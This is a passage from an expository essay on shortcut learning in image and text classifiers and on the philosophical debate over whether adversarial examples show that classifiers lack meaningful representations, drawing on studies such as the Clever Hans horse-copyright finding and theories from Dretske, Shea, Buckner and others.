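The program works backwards from the output and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The relevance fell on the horse for the deep network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier almost all of it could fall on the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a small copyright mark.

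In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the mark in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the mark from one photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it a horse. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the marks.

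These edits show that the mark could decide the label, but they cover only a few pictures. The mark can't account for the whole 80.5% score, because about four fifths of the horse photographs don't have it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the relevance maps by similarity and found four strategies. Two relied on the mark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. A third relied on the horse and its rider, and the fourth on hurdles and similar surroundings.

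The Fisher-vector classifier relied on context for other classes too. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and a boat that hid some of the water could count as evidence against "boat". It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the deep network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat. For sheep, the Fisher-vector classifier used the texture of the wool and the deep network used the outline. The deep network was far better at recognising sheep, with an average precision of 74% against 50%.

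### Was depth the reason?

The two classifiers differed in much more than depth. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the deep network had already learned from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses and is far larger and more varied than PASCAL VOC, the only dataset the Fisher-vector classifier learned from. The Fisher-vector classifier also computed separate features for eight regions of each picture, including the bottom left quarter, which made a mark in that corner easy to isolate.

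Resolution may also have mattered. The Fisher-vector classifier received pictures up to 480 pixels wide, and the deep network received crops of 227 pixels, in which small lettering is harder to read. The researchers also fine-tuned the deep network on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC but counted the marks in the 2007 edition, so the mark may have been a weaker cue in the deep network's training data.

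Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, trained a VGG16 network on the 2007 photographs and found that the mark did contribute to its "horse" score. They switched off random units to produce many variants of the network, then computed each pixel's relevance in every variant. In their example, the mark had positive relevance in at least 95% of the variants. They didn't edit the mark out, so it's unclear whether the network needed it to recognise the horse.

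In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a deep anomaly detector to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies. The highest anomaly scores fell on copyright marks in some pictures and on bars, grids and fences in others. The mark is unusually useful in this setup because it may distinguish PASCAL VOC from ImageNet as well as horses from other objects.

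The deep network that ignored the mark also relied on a shortcut. To make the pictures square, the researchers padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they looked through the relevance maps by hand, and found it only by grouping the maps automatically.

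Depth therefore doesn't protect a network from shortcuts in its training data. Broad training on other pictures probably explains much of the difference in the original comparison. Isolating the effect of depth would require training both classifiers from scratch on the same pictures at the same resolution, then removing the mark from every test picture that has it.

### How far does a deep network behave like a bag of patches?

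Brendel and Bethge used BagNets, which score small patches separately and average the scores, to see how much ordinary networks depend on how the parts of a picture are arranged. The class scores of BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches had correlations of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 with those of VGG-16. Two accurate classifiers will agree to some extent however they work, so Brendel and Bethge treat these figures as only a first hint.

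Scrambling the pictures is a more direct test. Brendel and Bethge used a program to generate images with nearly the same local statistics as the originals but a different layout. VGG-16 was 90.1% accurate on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions, many of which people find hard to recognise. The program doesn't work with ResNet or DenseNet, two families of deeper networks, so the result may not apply to them.

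Another test, which does work on deeper networks, checks whether distant parts of a picture interact. Brendel and Bethge blanked out small squares, first one at a time and then all together. If a classifier only adds up local evidence, the changes in its score from blanking each square should sum to the change from blanking them all. In VGG-16, this was nearly true for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

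They then hid about 13% of each picture, the 100 small squares that mattered most to a BagNet with 17-pixel patches. The deeper networks depended less on these squares. With them hidden, the average probability of the leading class was 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152.

The BagNets also show how many shortcuts ImageNet contains. They often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. Fingers are good evidence of a fish only within such a collection, but ordinary training doesn't penalise a deep network for using them.

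### Removing fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether deep networks depend on image statistics that people hardly need. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad shading to fine detail. One filter removed the finest waves, and another removed a random 10% of all waves, the same ones in every image. They chose the filters so that objects remained easy to recognise, but they judged this by eye instead of measuring people's accuracy.

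The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, depending on the images used for training.

| Training images | Test: original | Test: fine detail removed | Test: random waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Fine detail removed | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random waves removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on the original images made more than four times as many errors when the test images lacked fine detail. That detail wasn't essential to the task, because a network trained without it had an error rate of only 7.1% on the same test images. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely helped. The largest gap between test sets fell from about 20 points to 18 for networks trained on original images, and stayed at 28 points for networks trained on images with random waves removed.

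Training on all three kinds of image reduced the gap to about two points. Jo and Bengio doubt that such a network has learned more abstract concepts, and think it has probably just adapted to these particular filters. They may be right, but their experiment can't distinguish the two possibilities. A better experiment would test the network on images altered with a third filter that was left out of training.

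They didn't test any shallow classifiers, but the effect on a linear one is easy to work out. If F is the filter that removes fine detail, then

w·F(x) = F(w)·x,

so filtering the image changes the score exactly as filtering the weights would. A linear classifier with smooth weights loses almost nothing, while one with noisy weights, like Karpathy's most accurate ImageNet classifier, may lose a great deal. Reliance on fine detail thus depends on how training sets the weights, even in a model with no hidden layers.

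### Shape and texture in newer models

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the idea that image networks rely on texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and recorded which of the two a network named. The networks favoured texture and people favoured shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

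shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A model that named the shape in 60 pictures, the texture in 40 and something else in 900 would still have a shape bias of 60%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also gives examples in which the supposed texture contains outlines of the object it came from, so a "texture" answer may be a response to shape.

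Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture usually covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage with networks that pool evidence from the whole picture. They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into 9 or 36 squares and shuffling them, and weakened texture by smoothing the picture while trying to preserve its edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept, with the results of 20 people for comparison.

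| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But by the paper's own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape, so the table doesn't establish that shape matters more than texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet.

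The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all tested with the same changes to the images. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled, even though its architecture stayed the same. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people.

These results can be consistent with VGG-16's high accuracy on scrambled pictures because the two methods alter pictures differently. The program that Brendel and Bethge used preserves small patterns and moves them around. Cutting a 224-pixel picture into 36 squares leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, which breaks up larger patterns. With nine squares, each about 75 pixels wide, even the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. Both experiments fit a network that depends on patterns a few dozen pixels wide and makes limited use of the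 overall layout.

Texture still matters in recent models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image networks on small pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Standard networks mostly classified the pictures by texture, while those trained with language guidance relied much more on shape. The test shares the weaknesses of other conflict tests, but its finding about language agrees with CLIP's results.

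The cues a network uses also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with basic training throughout and found that removing colour hurt performance most on medical images, while smoothing texture hurt it most on satellite and aerial images. Texture isn't necessarily a superficial cue for recognising a wheat field from above.

### Shortcuts in text

Text datasets contain shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second, called the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed only the hypothesis to a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. It was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another. Always guessing the most common label would have scored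 about 35% on each. The people who wrote the hypotheses often used words like "nobody" to create a contradiction, so the classifier could guess the label without seeing the first sentence.

Transformers receive words in order but don't always need that order to classify text correctly. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words in several standard language tasks. Classifiers based on BERT kept between 75% and 90% of their correct predictions on many of the tasks. These figures overstate how well the classifiers coped, since one guessing at random between two labels would keep half of its correct predictions. Some tasks also depend little on word order. For example, a film review full of praise is usually still recognisable as positive when scrambled.

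In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested sentence pairs in which word order determines whether one sentence implies the other. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the two share nearly all their words. BERT, trained on a standard inference dataset, usually labelled such pairs as implications and scored far below chance on them. Adding similar examples to its training data largely corrected the problem. The network could already represent the difference, but its original training data had rarely required it to.

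Language models from 2025 and 2026 can use word order, since they write working computer programs, where swapping two symbols often changes the result or causes an error. But they may not use it in every classification task, particularly after fine-tuning on data where a few words are enough to identify the class.

### What a bag can't represent

A bag-of-words classifier can't be corrected in the same way, because it uses only word counts. No amount of training data can help it tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A sentence of ten different words has the same counts in all 3.6 million possible orders. If two of those orders should have different labels, the classifier must make an excessive-invariance error, because it gives both the same label.

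The limit comes from the features, not the shallow decision rule. A linear classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words is still shallow, but it separates the two headlines because only one contains "dog bites". It will miss differences that depend on words further apart unless the designer adds features for them.

A linear rule based on word counts also can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of other words. Suppose a classifier should label "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. The word "not" would need a negative weight to make "not good" negative and a positive weight to make "not bad" positive, and no single weight can do both. A kernel machine or a tree could learn the distinction from the same counts, because each phrase contains a different combination of words.

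Hand-designed image features also discard information before training begins. HOG usually ignores which side of an edge is brighter, so a greyscale photograph and its negative produce the same features. This can be useful because, as Jo and Bengio note, earlier work found that convolutional networks trained on ordinary pictures classify negatives poorly. But a HOG classifier may also be unable to tell a white horse from a black one against a mid-grey background.

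In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) made such losses visible by reconstructing images from HOG features. They examined false alarms from object detectors, such as a region wrongly labelled a car. The mistakes were obvious in the original photographs, but many looked much like the real object in the reconstructions. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not correct these errors, because the features had lost the details that distinguish the false alarms from real objects.

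Deep networks make excessive-invariance errors even when they keep all the information in an image. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this in 2018 with invertible networks, which convert an image into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be recovered exactly. A few of these numbers serve as class scores. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. This produced an image that looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network still contained all the information needed to tell the images apart, but the part that chose the label didn't use it.

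Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every relevant feature. Once a few features predict the label well, learning more of them reduces the loss very little. The same is true of a shallow classifier, and this probably explains the Fisher-vector classifier's reliance on the copyright mark better than any limit of Fisher vectors does. The classifier recognised some horses by the horse and rider, so its features could represent them. Retraining it on pictures without the mark would show how much better it could do with the same features.

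## Does being easy to fool show that a classifier has no meaningful representations?

When a classifier loses a cat because of changes that nobody can see, it is tempting to conclude that it never represented the cat at all. In steps, the argument is:

1. If a classifier represented cats, an invisible change to a picture of a cat wouldn't stop it from detecting the cat.
2. Invisible changes often do stop it.
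3. The classifier therefore doesn't represent cats, and only responds to patterns that accompany cats in ordinary pictures.

Goodfellow and colleagues came close to concluding in 2014 that easily fooled classifiers have no meaningful representations. They wrote that modern classifiers don't learn the concepts that determine the correct label, and compared them to a "Potemkin village", a false front that is convincing on natural data but not on inputs that rarely occur naturally. They said linear classifiers have the same problem, and thought deep networks had better prospects. A network with enough hidden units can give one constant output all around one training example and a different output around another, which a linear classifier can't do.

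Later writers have used adversarial examples to support narrower claims. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, cites them as evidence against the idea that networks build up concepts layer by layer. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks they show that networks rely partly on concepts that people don't use. Part of the disagreement arises because "representation" has at least three meanings in this debate.

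### Information, use and concepts

In the weakest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. In the strict version defined by the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state R indicates a condition C only if C is the case and, in normal circumstances, R makes C certain. This rules out error, because nothing can indicate a fire that isn't there. Looser versions require only that R makes C more likely.

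Correlation alone also doesn't determine what a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives an example based on Jerry Fodor's work. Suppose dogs normally trigger a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light triggers it too. The state might mean "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse" and be right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

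In a stronger sense, a state is a representation only if it is also used for something. Dretske proposed that a representation has the function of indicating something, and can fail at it as a heart can fail to pump blood. Ruth Millikan focused on the systems that respond to a signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates her view with beavers that slap the water with their tails to make other beavers dive. On her view, the slap means danger because diving helped past beavers only when there was danger.

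Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, extends this approach to systems trained with feedback. In his theory, a state represents the condition whose correlation with that state best explains how the system succeeds at its task. Whether the system represents or misrepresents the world then helps to explain whether it succeeds or fails.

In the most demanding sense, a meaningful representation has to be a concept like the ones people have. Freiesleben identifies two things that concepts let people do. One is to sort objects, so someone with the concept of a metro can recognise both Munich's and London's as examples. The other is to perform tasks, so a child who has learned addition can solve new sums. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes with negative ones. A classifier with the concept of a cat would have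 to recognise cats in different poses and lighting, and ignore changes that don't matter.

| Part of a classifier | Does it carry information? | Does the classifier use it? | Is it like a human concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "refinance" and its weight in a spam filter | Yes, the word makes spam more likely | Yes, the word changes the score by a fixed amount | No, "home loan" is an unrelated feature |
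| The count of a wheel-like visual word | Yes, it makes a vehicle more likely | Yes, if its weight isn't zero | No, the count ignores how the wheels are arranged |
| A hidden feature that responds to cats | Yes, if it responds more to cats than to other things | Only if changing it changes the output | Perhaps in part, depending on what else triggers it |

The spam filter's weight for a word is the same for every email and reflects how strongly the word was associated with spam in training, while the word count describes the email being classified. The filter's total score is a better candidate for a representation of spam than either one, because many different wordings can produce a high total.

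That variety matters in Shea's theory, which requires a system to produce the same outcome from a range of inputs. He considers a thermostat that uses both sunlight and thermal expansion to keep a room at a steady temperature. The thermostat probably counts as having representations, but mentioning them adds little to an ordinary causal explanation of how it works. The same could be true of a linear spam filter, because its weights are enough to explain every decision.

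Shea also applies his theory to ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992. He imagines training it to sort objects into two boxes using features such as size and brightness. Each unit in its middle layer responds most to one familiar object, and the output layer combines these responses into a score for each box. A middle unit's activity correlates with the object's visible features, the object itself, and its category. Shea concludes that the unit represents the object, because this best explains how the network gets from features to categories.

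ALCOVE works much like a kernel machine. If Shea is right about ALCOVE, a classifier doesn't need a deep stack of learned layers to have representations in the sense that involves use.

### Can a mistake show that nothing is represented?

The first step of the argument fails if "representation" is meant in the sense that involves use, because a system that misrepresents a cat as a dog must represent something. Duede makes the same point about scientific models, most of which misrepresent their targets in some way. Many philosophers go further and treat the possibility of error as essential to representation.

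*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three criteria from Jacqueline Harding: a pattern of activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must in principle be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Neither view treats an error as proof that nothing is represented.

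A mistake can still raise doubts about *what* a classifier represents. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down to mud without oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The magnets may then be misrepresenting the direction of the mud, or they may be correctly indicating the direction of the local magnetic field.

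When an adversarial example makes a network label a cat "dog", one of the network's features may be wrongly signalling a dog, or it may be correctly signalling a faint pattern that usually accompanies dogs. The attack succeeds either way, so its success doesn't show which description is right.

Shea concludes that the bacteria represent nothing, because they respond to only one kind of signal. That conclusion is less plausible for a network feature that responds to dogs from many angles. But if faint patterns activate the feature as strongly as a dog's head does, "dog" is probably a poor description of what it represents. The pattern of errors can therefore be evidence about what the feature represents, but it doesn't show that the feature represents nothing.

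The argument also doesn't separate shallow classifiers from deep ones, since both are vulnerable. Resistance to attack doesn't show that a classifier has meaningful representations either. Adding words to spam can't fool a filter with no negative weights, but that filter understands email no better than an ordinary one does.

### People can be fooled too

If being fooled by an altered picture showed that a system didn't represent cats, the same argument might apply to people too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an experiment in which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that could fool people with limited time to look. In one example, people often mistook an altered picture of a cat for one of a dog.

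He also describes work by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone on images that look meaningless but that networks label with high confidence. When people had to guess which label a computer would choose, they did much better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. But guessing a computer's answer isn't the same as being fooled, so this experiment doesn't show that people share the networks' weakness.

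One reply is that people's mistakes follow a different pattern. Someone who mistakenly sees a dog when glancing at a picture can look again, and someone who knows that a straight stick looks bent in water doesn't conclude that it is bent. Networks can fail on pictures that look normal to people and that people label correctly.

According to Freiesleben, networks often fail to learn which evidence should take priority. A panda's shape should settle what the animal is, even if its fur has a texture that suggests a gibbon. Networks also often fail to learn which features cause the outcome. Buying a bird has changed a model's decision about a loan, but it doesn't make anyone more creditworthy, even if people with more pets repay their loans more often.

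This reply shows persuasively that many classifiers lack some of the abilities that come with human concepts. A linear classifier, for example, cannot let one kind of evidence decide the classification, because enough small contributions can always outweigh a large one. But a system without these abilities may still carry information about cats and use it.

### Signal, noise or artefact?

It isn't even clear that networks respond to the wrong patterns. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that some of the fragile patterns behind adversarial examples do predict the label. Buckner thinks people have been too quick to divide such patterns into signal, which reflects the world, and noise, which doesn't. He adds a third category, artefacts, which are useful for prediction but arise partly from how a system processes its input.

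A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about where the light is coming from, but its shape and colour depend partly on the camera's lens. Buckner's second example comes from when he lived in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees as he cycled through one particular forest gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

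His third example comes from signal processing. A sum of enough smooth waves closely approximates a signal that jumps suddenly, but it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. The overshoot shows where the jump is, but the sum's value there is wrong.

Shallow image classifiers also have artefacts. The strong edges that HOG can detect in a clear sky come partly from the sky and partly from HOG's rescaling step. These artefacts are easier to explain than a deep network's because an engineer chose that step.

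A pattern that people can't see can still be a real feature rather than an artefact. Buckner points out that many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. He suggests two ways to tell real features from artefacts. One is triangulation, analysing the same data with very different methods and checking whether the same feature appears. The other is intervention. A migraine aura seen while looking at a forest fails this test, because treating the aura changes nothing about the forest.

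Transfer attacks are a limited form of triangulation. If a change computed on a linear classifier also fools a deep network, the pattern it exploits probably isn't a product of the network's depth. But the two models usually learn from the same pictures, so an artefact of the camera or the file format would appear in both. Buckner acknowledges a related problem, that researchers need to know which parts of a method produce an artefact before they know which ones to vary.

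If the patterns are artefacts, the Potemkin comparison is partly right, because the classifier is relying on something other than the animal. If they are real features that people can't perceive, the classifier recognises cats differently from how people do. Attack success can't show which is true either.

### Does depth bring abstraction?

Buckner had earlier argued, in *Empiricism without magic* (2018), that deep convolutional networks process information by what he called transformational abstraction, which is qualitatively different from how earlier networks process it. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) describes the network as repeatedly transforming its input to emphasise what matters for the task and control for variation that doesn't, such as an object's position.

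Duede objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below, but it doesn't follow that the layers contain simple concepts that combine into complex ones. He compares the process to photographing a painting of an orchard. The photograph represents the painting, and it contains information about the orchard only if both the painting and the photograph preserve that information. Adversarial examples show that networks don't reliably preserve such information.

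Duede thinks a deep network does represent its target, but in the way a highly idealised scientific model does. For example, physicists have simulated fluids on a grid where time advances in steps. The simulation can reproduce the overall flow, but its grid points don't correspond to parts of a real fluid. By contrast, nearly every variable in an ordinary linear regression stands for something measurable. Duede finds no good evidence that the internal parts of deep networks correspond to the world in this detailed way.

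By this standard, a linear spam filter is a more detailed representation than a deep network, since each weight belongs to a known word. However, the weights describe vocabulary, not what the sender wants. They can also be hard to interpret individually, because if two words always appear together, training can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing any prediction.

Recent theory gives Buckner some support. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure whether a network represents a difference the same way in different contexts. For example, they take the step from the network's average activity for red circles to its average activity for red squares, and compare it with the same step for blue shapes. Their score α is the cosine of the angle between the two steps, so it equals 1 when the steps point in the same direction and 0 when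 they are at right angles.

They show that α increases with depth in a simplified network without nonlinear steps. Such a network can compute only what a single linear classifier can, so the improvement is in how it organises information internally. But nonlinear steps weakened the alignment, and in a deep convolutional network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α levelled off well below 1. So depth can help produce abstraction, but real networks may achieve it only partly, and the result doesn't confirm the mechanism Buckner proposed.

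Freiesleben takes a position between Buckner's and Duede's. He argues that networks probably learn a mix of human and non-human concepts, but rarely store a human concept in a single unit. Part of a model counts as representing a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it changes how the concept affects predictions.

The best-known evidence that single units represent concepts is weak by this standard. David Bau and colleagues compared the area of an image that activates a unit with the area that people label as, for example, an aeroplane. They counted a match if the shared area was more than 4% of the two areas combined, and even in their best examples it was only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "aeroplane". In a follow-up study, removing a unit typically lowered accuracy on the related class by about 8%, though in one extreme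 case by 50%.

These results count against the idea that single units represent concepts, but not against concepts spread over many units, which is where Yang and colleagues look for them. Freiesleben also describes an intermediate view from Florian Boge, who argues that networks develop stand-ins for concepts. A stand-in can be used like the concept in certain situations but lacks its meaning and its connections to other concepts. Visual words also fit this description well. A wheel-like patch can help to identify a bicycle, but nothing in the classifier connects the patch with rolling.

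### Better evidence than attack success

Three other kinds of evidence are more informative about what a classifier represents. The simplest is which changes to an input don't change the classifier's label. A classifier with something like a concept of a cat should avoid both oversensitivity (changing the label when the image still shows a cat) and excessive invariance (keeping the label when it no longer does). Standard attacks test only for oversensitivity.

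Shallow classifiers do well here when the designer has chosen the right things to ignore. If a cat moves across a picture, the counts in a bag of visual words stay nearly the same, as they should. But they may also barely change if someone cuts the cat into pieces and scatters them. Deep networks can learn which changes to ignore, though the evidence on texture and word order shows that they often learn only what they need to fit their training data.

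The second kind of evidence comes from changing an internal feature and checking whether the classifier's behaviour changes as it should if the feature represents what researchers think it does. Landau and Keren argue that correlations can't replace such tests. They cite mathematical work from 2026 showing that larger models have more opportunities for internal activity to correlate by accident with whatever a researcher is looking for.

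This test is easy to carry out on a linear spam filter. Setting the weight of "refinance" to zero removes a known amount from the score of every email that contains the word, as we would expect if the feature represented the word. If it represented offers of credit, the change should also affect an email that offers a "home loan" without mentioning "refinance", but it doesn't. The filter therefore passes the test for representing a word but not for representing offers of credit, which would be more interesting.

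For a deep network, researchers first have to find the feature. In one method that Freiesleben describes, they train a logistic regression to separate pictures that show a concept from pictures that don't, using the activity in one of the network's layers. The regression's weights give a direction for the concept. The researchers then move the activity along that direction and see whether the network's predictions change. Tests of this kind suggest that networks use red and other colours to recognise fire engines.

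The method depends heavily on the choice of pictures. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction labelled "basketball" may represent the colour orange. One could check by testing it on orange fruit and on basketballs of other colours. The results may still not settle what the direction represents, because *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) leaves open whether a feature's content depends on its inputs, its effects on behaviour, its training examples or its relations to other features.

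The third kind of evidence is that engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to a second task with little new data. Freiesleben argues that this wouldn't work if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its first dataset. This reuse doesn't show that the features are human concepts, since a texture could also be useful for both tasks.

Yang and colleagues' score makes the link between abstraction and reuse more precise. Suppose that a linear classifier learns to tell squares from circles using only red examples, and then has to classify blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

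Φ(−α · d / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle in the network's activity, and σ is the spread of individual examples. If d is four times σ, the error rate is 2% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5 and 50% when α = 0.

A high α alone doesn't show that a classifier has meaningful representations. In a bag of words, adding "refund" to an email changes the word counts in the same way whatever else the email says. The alignment is therefore perfect, even though the counts contain no information about refunds beyond the word itself.

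Shallow classifiers generally do worse than deep networks when reused on new tasks or data, because the parts that carry over were mostly designed by people rather than learned. The same SIFT descriptors can serve a horse classifier, a boat classifier and an image search engine, but the weights learned for horses are little use for boats. When Pajola and colleagues trained text filters on one email collection and tested them on another, logistic regression's score fell much further than DistilBERT's. DistilBERT had already learned from a large amount of general text, so we can't credit its advantage to depth alone.
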